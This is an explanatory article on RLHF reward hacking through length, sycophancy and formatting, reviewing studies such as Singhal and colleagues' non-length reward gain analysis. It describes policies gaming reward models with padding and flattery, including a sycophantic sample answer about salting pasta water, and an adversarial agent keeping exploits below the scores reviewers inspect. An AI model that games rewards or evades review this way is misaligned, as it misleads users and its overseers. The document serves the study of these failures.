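# Small, widespread reward gains from length, agreement and style, and why reviewing only the top scores can miss them

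## How outputs get reward scores, and two ways the scores can be gamed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits qualities such as helpfulness or good tone, because few people can define them but most can say which of two replies they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they train the first model to write answers that score well.

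The score is a proxy for quality and doesn't always match it. An answer may score higher because it is more accurate or clearer, or because of a *surface feature*. Surface features are properties such as length, agreement with the user, confident tone or heavy formatting, which can change while the substance stays the same.

### From preference pairs to a score

The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model on example answers and produces the *starting model*, or SFT model. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Each *preference pair* records which answer the person chose, but not why.

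The *reward model* learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. To connect numbers to choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

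Lambert points out that only differences in score matter here, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward of 3.1 therefore means nothing on its own. Researchers can measure a reward gain only by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's under the same reward model.

The formula does not separate the reason for a choice from features that happened to accompany it. If the longer answer won more often in the training pairs, a reward model that adds a little for length will fit those pairs better, whether people wanted the length itself or the information that came with it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses response length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as representative examples of such spurious attributes, and cites Singhal and colleagues' 2023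 work on length.

### Training against the score

In the last step the model in training, the *policy*, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a *KL penalty* from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy, $\pi$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_0$. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The reward model learned from answers that the starting model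 wrote, so its scores are most trustworthy for similar answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to that training distribution.

The penalty discourages strange text more than padding. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in ten with a compliment to the user, and the policy learns to do so every time. The logarithm of the ratio is then ln 10, about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses for an experiment on legal questions, the penalty is just under 0.05 points per answer, so a compliment that raises the score by 0.2 still yields a net gain. A string of characters that the starting model would produce once in a billion answers incurs a penalty of about 0.41 at the same setting, and the policy would hardly ever produce it in the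 first place.

Two algorithms are common for this step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network to predict how much reward to expect, and raises the probability of text that scores higher than predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network's prediction with the mean reward of a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts this mean from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

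Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small rewards for surface features can have large effects. Four answers that score 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so GRPO converts their scores to −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2 convert to the same values. So when the answers to a prompt differ mainly in padding, a 0.2 bonus for padding pushes the policy as hard as a two-point gap in substance would. The same bonus has little effect when the answers vary widely in substance.

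### The same mean from two different distributions

Training reports often reduce the distribution of scores in a batch of outputs to its mean. As an example of an output, suppose a user says they salt their pasta water to make it boil faster, and asks whether this works. A short answer might be: "No, a spoonful of salt makes no noticeable difference to the boiling time. Cooks add it for taste."

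A padded and more agreeable version might read: "Great question, and you're right that salt does change how water boils! That said, a spoonful makes no noticeable difference to the boiling time. Cooks mainly add it for taste, so you're doing the right thing by salting your water. I hope this helps!"

The padded answer contains the same facts but leaves out the plain "no". Suppose the reward model gives the short answer 1.0 and the padded one 1.2 (the numbers are invented). The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 55% chance that people will choose the padded answer, barely above even. Nobody who read only the padded answer would report it as an exploit.

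If the policy treats 1,000 answers in this way and each gains 0.2, the mean reward rises by 0.2. This is a *widespread small gain*. A *rare large exploit* could raise the mean by the same amount. If ten of the answers contained a trick worth 20 points each and the other 990 stayed as they were, the mean would rise by 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.2.

On a chart of the scores, the widespread gain shifts the whole distribution to the right without changing its shape. The mean and median both rise by 0.2, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. The rare exploit leaves the median and most of the distribution where they were, but puts ten scores far to the right. Those ten make up the entire *top tail*, here the top 1% of scores.

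Both patterns occur in practice. One failure Lambert lists is the repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that happen to raise the score because of quirks in the reward model's training. This trick can produce outliers, at least until the policy uses it everywhere. The common signs he lists in early chat models are quite different: stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, excessive apology and pandering to the user. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call exploiting such superficial traits the most common form of reward hacking, and name verbosity, sycophancy, inflated politeness and formatting as typical cases. They base this judgement on reading the literature and did not count cases.

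### Over-optimisation

Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that the score is meant to measure, and nobody observes it directly. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better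 gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. Its effect resembled stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

Their design leaves out one error that matters for padding. The gold model was trained on human choices, so if the people who made those choices leaned towards long or flattering answers, the model would have learned the same leaning, and some padding would have counted as real quality in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their setting does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

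Sahoo and Shenk describe a recent case in which the true reward is a matter of fact. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward was a hand-written formula that counted case citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 held-out questions, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193. Almost the whole distribution of lengths moved, and it also narrowed because most answers now reached the 256-token limit. Citation counts, which had been close to zero, rose to an average of 0.6 per answer and developed a tail on the right. The same training run can therefore shift one feature broadly and another unevenly.

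Accuracy in that experiment fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the answers hit the limit before they reached the line meant for the "yes" or "no". The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so by the published rates its average fell only from about +0.10 to about +0.04. A flat average for true quality can hide a large change in behaviour, just as a rising average for the proxy can. Because Sahoo and Shenk wrote length into the reward themselves, their experiment cannot show how strongly a reward model trained on human preferences, as in RLHF, would favour length.

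### Where each kind of failure shows in the scores

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is the general idea behind over-optimisation. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into four mechanisms, which affect a distribution of scores differently.

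In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals true quality plus random error, so selecting high scores also favors errors that raise the score. The overstatement grows with the score. Gao and colleagues work out the case where quality and error are normally distributed. If error accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is truly 1.5 points better on average, and one that scores 4 points above is 3 points better. True quality still rises with the score in this model, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the relation can reverse among the top scores when the errors have heavy enough tails.

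In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks quality over the ordinary range of answers but not outside it. Typical outputs avoid the problem, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). Which outputs count as extreme depends on the answers used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues expect this variant to cause most of the eventual decline in their gold scores, because training moves the policy's answers outside the range of that data. After enough training, an average answer may fall where only the starting model's most unusual answers did, in which case the failure is no longer confined to the top scores in the current batch.

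The *causal* variant arises when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it, as padding does with length. In the preference data, longer answers may be better because well-informed writers have more to say. A policy that adds words without adding information raises the score but not the quality. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's illustrations is a teacher who changes the pupils' marks. If the teacher adds five marks to every paper, the class average rises by five, but nobody has learned anything and the same paper still ranks first. The causal variant can appear at any score, because a few extra sentences can be added to bad and excellent answers alike.

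In the *adversarial* variant, an agent has different goals from the person who set the metric and acts with the metric in mind. Its exploits can appear anywhere in the score distribution. An agent that knew reviewers read only the highest-scoring outputs could keep its exploits' scores below that range. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak for such strategies.

Answer length is the standard example of a feature that can fall into more than one of these categories. Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate both the causal and the extremal variants. If length merely correlates with how much information an answer contains, padding never helps. If longer answers are better up to some point, the early growth in length is an improvement, and the problem starts only beyond the range that the preference data covered. They add that, in their other experiments, policies that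 wrote very long answers where people would prefer short ones were a real problem.

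## The case that longer answers explain much of the measured gain

Length is the easiest surface feature to count, so it is the easiest to test as an explanation for higher scores. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023, revised for the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024), Singhal, Xu and colleagues make the strongest case that length explains most of the reward gain. They trained models with RLHF on three datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On two of the datasets, most of the gain disappeared in this comparison. The models dated from 2023 and had 7 billion parameters, so the results describe early, open RLHF and may not hold for current systems.

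### An earlier control for length

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human preferences to train models that summarise text. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries, but the model's summaries also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore used logistic regression to estimate how often people would choose the model's summary if both had the same length. The adjustment lowered the preference by about 5%, and the model's summaries still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and one of the same size without feedback training. The reward model also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

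By these figures, length accounted for some of the improvement, but less than half. Later RLHF projects also reported longer outputs, and according to Singhal and colleagues, most of them dismissed the increase as an artifact of PPO.

### Three datasets and 500 prompts each

The preferences in the three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* come from different sources. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each conversation, with a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one that was meant to lose.

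Using LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for each dataset and then used PPO to train a policy against it. They sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset before and after PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Rewards also rose, but longer answers had scored higher even before PPO, so the policy might have learned to write better answers or simply longer ones.

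The published samples contain both. One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll off the bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, adding safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluding that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". Another question is which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options in a long paragraph.

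### Non-length reward gain

To measure how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide. In each bin they took the mean reward of the trained model's answers and subtracted the mean reward of the starting model's. Then they averaged these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers it held from both models together. They call the result the *non-length reward gain* (NRG):

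$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{SFT}} + n_b^{\text{PPO}}}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of a model's answers in bin $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their mean reward, and $N$ is the total number of answers from both models.

Suppose each model writes 100 answers and there are only two bins, short and long. The starting model writes 80 short answers with a mean reward of 0 and 20 long ones with a mean of 1, so its overall mean is 0.20. The trained model writes 20 short answers with a mean of 0.1 and 80 long ones with a mean of 1.1, so its overall mean is 0.90, a total gain of 0.70. Within each bin, the trained model scores only 0.10 higher. Each bin holds 100 of the 200 answers and so has a weight of one half, which makes the NRG 0.10, or 14% of the total gain. The other 0.60 comes from the trained model writing 60 more long answers,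 since a long answer scores one point more than a short one.

The table gives the measured values. The high-penalty runs use a KL coefficient of 0.12 in place of the standard 0.04.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain, standard PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| NRG, standard PPO | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| NRG as a share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Total reward gain, high KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
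| NRG, high KL penalty | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| NRG as a share of the gain | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Longer answers account for between 73% and 98% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, depending on the run, but a little under half on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack differs because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, and because technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

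The average WebGPT answer gained 130 tokens and 0.82 reward points. If the reward rises evenly with length, that is about 0.13 points for every 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with one extra sentence has a 53% chance of beating the same answer without it. All 130 tokens together raise the chance to 69%. This is a small, widespread gain like the one in the pasta example.

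### How far the ratios can be trusted

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because NRG compares answers of the same length, which the two models rarely wrote on WebGPT or Stack under standard PPO. A length bin with two answers from the starting model and ninety from the trained one gets a large weight, even though one side of the comparison has only two answers. A bin with answers from only one model provides no comparison.

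The high-penalty runs were meant to improve this comparison, and on WebGPT they did. The average answer had 120 tokens, close to the starting model's 100, so far more answers were comparable. The resulting 15.1% is the better estimate, and it still means length accounts for 85% of the gain, though the total gain in that run was only 0.20. On the other two datasets, the stronger penalty barely changed the average length (250 tokens on Stack, 97 on RLCD), so it did little to improve the comparison.

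Singhal and colleagues capped sampled answers at 256 tokens, and the average on Stack after PPO was 257, so practically every answer must have reached the cap. Some of the published samples do break off in mid-sentence. Once its answers reach the cap, a policy can't gain any more from length, so length's share of the gain on Stack might have been larger with a higher cap.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of totals. Mean rewards in a separate table imply gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 under standard PPO, while the NRG table gives 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94. If the NRG values stayed the same, the ratios would become about 3%, 70% and 23%. For Stack with the high penalty, the implied gain is 0.25, below the published NRG of 0.37. With either set of totals, the datasets rank in the same order and length dominates on WebGPT and RLCD, but the "about half" figure for Stack is much less secure.

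Even with perfect data, NRG would not separate padding from substance. If longer answers are more often right, the reward for being right counts towards the length effect. Singhal and colleagues accept this, and write that length may be a legitimate feature to optimise because longer answers may be more informative. Their ratios measure how much reward came with longer answers, so a reader would still have to judge whether the extra text was worth having.

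### Training on length alone

A second experiment needs no bins. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO again but replaced the reward model with a rule that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, an answer of 156 scores 1, and anything longer loses points. The rule contains no information about the question or what people prefer. The KL penalty stayed in place.

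To compare the results, they used AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which picks the better of two answers. As a baseline without any training, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often each method beat an ordinary answer from the starting model, with the average length in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
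|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of such a win rate is about two percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable on every dataset. By this test, PPO with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences had no visible advantage over PPO with a reward based only on length.

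In the October 2023 version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also compared the length-only policy directly with the standard one, and the results were somewhat more favorable to the reward model. The length-only policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, again close to a tie, but only 43% on Stack. The two policies had looked equal on Stack when each was compared with the starting model, so win rates against a weak common baseline can hide a real difference. NRG was also highest on Stack, which makes it plausible that the reward model had learned something there beyond length.

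If the simulated annotators favour long answers, both policies win by being long, and their similar win rates are weak evidence about quality. Singhal and colleagues raise this problem and so put more weight on their other measurements. Evaluations that adjust for length came later. On WebGPT and RLCD, however, a bias towards length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only policy had a win rate of 56% at 118 tokens, while the longest of eight samples had 48% at 141 tokens. On RLCD, the figures were 64% at 98 tokens and 52% at 117.

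This answer to the objection also weakens the view it defends, because if longer answers lost and shorter ones won, training on length had improved something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. It discourages strange text more than ordinary prose, so the policy could reach the target length with a smaller penalty by adding description than by repeating itself. The run without a penalty fits this explanation, since its answers were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD and won less often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, on two of the three datasets, the policy learned little from the learned reward that it did not also learn from a crude length rule with a KL penalty. This is a narrower claim than "RLHF only adds words".

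### How a weak preference becomes a strong correlation

The preference data favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores track length much more closely. The longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated their lengths with their scores, finding average correlations of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring these shows that, in a linear fit, length alone accounts for roughly half, 30% and 45% of the variation in scores within a prompt, respectively.

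The reward model's scores could have a 0.72 correlation with length, even though longer answers won only 55.7% of comparisons, because the model had learned little else. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% win rate corresponds to a lead of just 0.23 points. But correlation measures how closely scores follow length, regardless of the size of the bonus, so the scores of a reward model that had learned only a small bonus for length would follow length almost perfectly. The WebGPT reward model was close to this. It matched the human choice on 61.5% of held-out pairs, six points better than always choosing the longer answer, while the Stack and RLCD reward models reached 70% and 80%.

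The reward model's training supports this reading. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's margin on each preference pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the margin was large and positive, and the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning the model was confidently wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the lowest NRG. The researchers conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may disproportionately influence the scores.

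Three further checks suggest that the push towards length comes from data about helpfulness, and that neither PPO nor a separate reward model is needed to produce it. A larger reward model, based on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was only slightly more accurate. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened the answers, for instance from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its correlation with length was about −0.3 and PPO did not make answers longer.

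### Attempts to hold length down

If features other than length were driving the reward, a policy that couldn't write longer answers should still have improved. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of limiting length during PPO: the stronger KL penalty, a penalty on length, leaving very long answers out of the updates, and rescaling the rewards. In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO. Several runs failed because the reward did not rise, which happened on WebGPT and Stack with the length penalty, and on Stack and RLCD when very long answers were left out.

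One of these results strongly supports the view that much of the reward for length did not reflect better answers. With rescaled rewards, the WebGPT policy wrote 128 tokens on average instead of 230, and its mean reward was 0.30 points lower, but it still won 49% of comparisons against the standard policy. The roughly one hundred extra tokens per answer had raised the score but barely affected the simulated annotators' preferences. The same method did worse on the other datasets, winning 46% of comparisons on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

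Changing the preference data had larger and less consistent effects. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalanced pairs can't have been the only source of the correlation.

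Stack is the exception. After balancing, the reward model kept an accuracy of 61.9%, and its scores had almost no correlation with length. The policy trained on it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. So PPO can improve answers while shortening them, if the reward model relies on something other than length. Some of that 57% may reflect the length cap, which cut off most of the standard policy's answers, while a 148-token answer usually finishes.

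The researchers also added pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different one. This lowered the correlation of reward with length to 0.35–0.43 without hurting accuracy. On WebGPT, the policy then wrote answers of 139 tokens and performed as well as the standard PPO policy. On RLCD, however, its answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. A lower correlation evidently doesn't guarantee shorter answers, and later methods try to remove the reward for length more directly.

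### Newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues warned in 2023 that their findings might not apply to larger closed models, or to models like Meta's Llama 2 that use far more preference data. Testing this would require only the lengths and scores of two sets of answers, but nobody appears to have published an NRG decomposition for a reward model from 2025 or 2026. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, still cites the 2023 experiments as the "cleanest precedent" for a quality gain that comes mostly from length, but notes that the evidence is entirely from chat models.

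Reward models have changed in how they treat length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

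A milder preference for length also appears in *PIKA* (2025), which describes a set of synthetic training data. For 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the reward model scored the longest answer highest in 30.8% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. This figure pools answers to different prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the within-prompt correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, but it suggests that length no longer dominates the scores.

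Training against a modern reward model can still favour longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a substantial length bias in the baseline method for training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model of 2025. The paper proposes rescaling rewards relative to each group of answers to counter this bias.

Some growth in length does not come from the reward, though. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that most of the extra length in its RLHF training was in this reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The Qwen3 models that showed the length bias were non-reasoning versions, so unscored reasoning does not explain their results. Anyone repeating the NRG calculation on a reasoning model would have to count only the scored text.

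Rubric-based rewards may also favor longer answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which the reward depends on how many rubric items an answer satisfies. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers met more of the items that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to meeting items that require something to be absent. The analysis is correlational, so it does not establish that the rubric caused the growth.

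The closest thing to a modern test suggests that length explains little of the gain. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used PPO and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model on mathematics problems, using a program that checks the final answer. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the chat-trained model won 79.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent and the maths-trained model won 64.2%. After an adjustment that discounts length and formatting, the figures were 77.0% and 62.8%. The gap shrank from 15.2 points to 14.2, so these features explain about one point of it. The chat-trained model also improved from 71.6% to 79.2% on a mathematics test, where a judge's preference for long answers does not affect the score.

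These are win rates and test scores, however, and they could fail to show that a large share of a reward gain came from length. Yin and colleagues also started with a base model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whereas the 2023 experiments started with SFT models. A base model has more to learn about answering questions, which leaves more room for gains unrelated to length.

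## The case that length and style are part of what people want

A reward gain that comes with longer answers can be a gain in quality. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may be better served by 150 words than by 30, because the longer answer has room to explain when to see a doctor. Even when headings and lists add no facts, they can help a reader find the right step. On this view, raters who consistently choose longer, better organised answers are showing developers what they want, and a reward model that learns this preference is accurate.

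The disagreement is about why people approve of long answers. If they approve because of what the extra text contains, length is just a sign of quality. But if they would approve equally of extra text that adds nothing, the preference is a bias that a policy can exploit.

A preference for longer answers is harder to judge than a preference for answers on one side of the screen. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 staff found voters favouring the answer on the left in one type of comparison, and corrected for it. Nobody would defend that preference, because moving an answer from right to left doesn't change what it says, whereas adding a paragraph usually does.

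### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects approval mainly through information. They split the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the answer and $e$ the judge. *Desirability*, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and Hu and colleagues define it as independent of length. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is meant to capture how much the answer adds given the prompt.

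The formula is an assumption, and the experiments test only whether each part matters. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark under various prompts. The same model then judged each answer against its own ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Answers that repeated the ordinary answer three times, which adds length but no information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, although their entropy was similar to that of the ordinary answers. Detailed answers won 66% of comparisons, and concise ones won 16%.

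These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but not one with a milder bias. Tripled text and irrelevant detail are obvious faults, and a policy is more likely to learn subtle padding, such as the compliment and closing line in the pasta answer. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a fact is useful.

The two parts also overlap more than their definitions allow. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write within set word ranges, its win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913. They suggest that overlong answers become less consistent, which would mean that desirability depends on length.

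A language model made all of these judgements. They may be a poor guide to quality, since *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people with expertise in language models, but only about three kinds of answer: concise, detailed, and "enhanced", where the prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic. The table shows how often these people preferred each kind to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answer, and to one it had written within the same 200-word range.

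| | Against the ordinary answer | Against an answer of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the length roughly halves each win rate's distance from 50%. The detailed answers, for instance, won 61.6% of the time against the ordinary answer and 56.0% against the length-matched one. The half that disappeared could reflect padding or information, because a longer opponent has room for more of both. The half that remained probably reflects something else, such as better-chosen content, though two answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words.

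Hu and colleagues tested ten reward models, and all of them scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. They present this as length bias, but their human raters put the answers in the same order, so the order alone doesn't show that the reward models were wrong.

The same method gives a more favourable estimate of preference training than the ratios of Singhal and colleagues. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points against ordinary answers and 3.2 points against length-matched ones. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.3 and 7.0 points. So 68% of the smaller model's gain and 84% of the larger model's remained after matching. Some of the remaining gain may still come from length, because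 the length ranges used for matching are wide. The smaller model's answers grew from an average of 204 words to 283, and both averages fall within the same range.

### When raters choose the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that if people want length in some cases, a correction that suppresses it everywhere should cause new errors. They expect readers to want a long answer to a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" and a short one to a question about what makes garlic spicy.

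Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and compared the standard method with two corrections, length balancing (as in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues) and ODIN, and with an adaptive method of their own. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length output before policy training. The failure rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the answer that raters had rejected above the one they had chosen.

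| | Failures where raters chose the longer answer | Failures where raters chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Length balancing | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive method | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Both corrections more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which answer raters chose, not by what the prompt called for. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on these pairs and would always fail on the rest, while one that picked at random would fail on half of each. Any correction that weakens the preference for length will therefore tend to raise the failure rate on these pairs and lower it on the rest.

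The three-to-four-point drop in overall accuracy is better evidence because it covers both groups. It means that length helped to predict what raters chose. It doesn't show whether they chose well, because accuracy is calculated by counting their choices as correct.

In the adaptive method, the prompt determines how much length counts:

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score, and $w$ is a weight the reward model learns to predict from the prompt alone. This adaptive version was one point more accurate than the standard one, and its scores had almost no correlation with answer length (−0.02, compared with 0.51 for the standard model). So the standard model's strong general preference for length was largely unnecessary for predicting these raters' preferences. The gain in accuracy may not be reliable, though, because the adaptive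 version was slightly less accurate with two other base models.

Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. The adaptive reward model shortened the average answer by about 13% compared with the standard one, and its policy won 37% of comparisons against the standard policy and lost 28%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Length balancing cut the average answer by more than half, and its policy won 25% and lost 45%. The second result may again reflect a judge's bias toward long answers.

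### Setting the length term to zero

People who rank models have to decide whether to give credit for length. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 Turbo judge to compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Prompting a model for more detail easily inflates this score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

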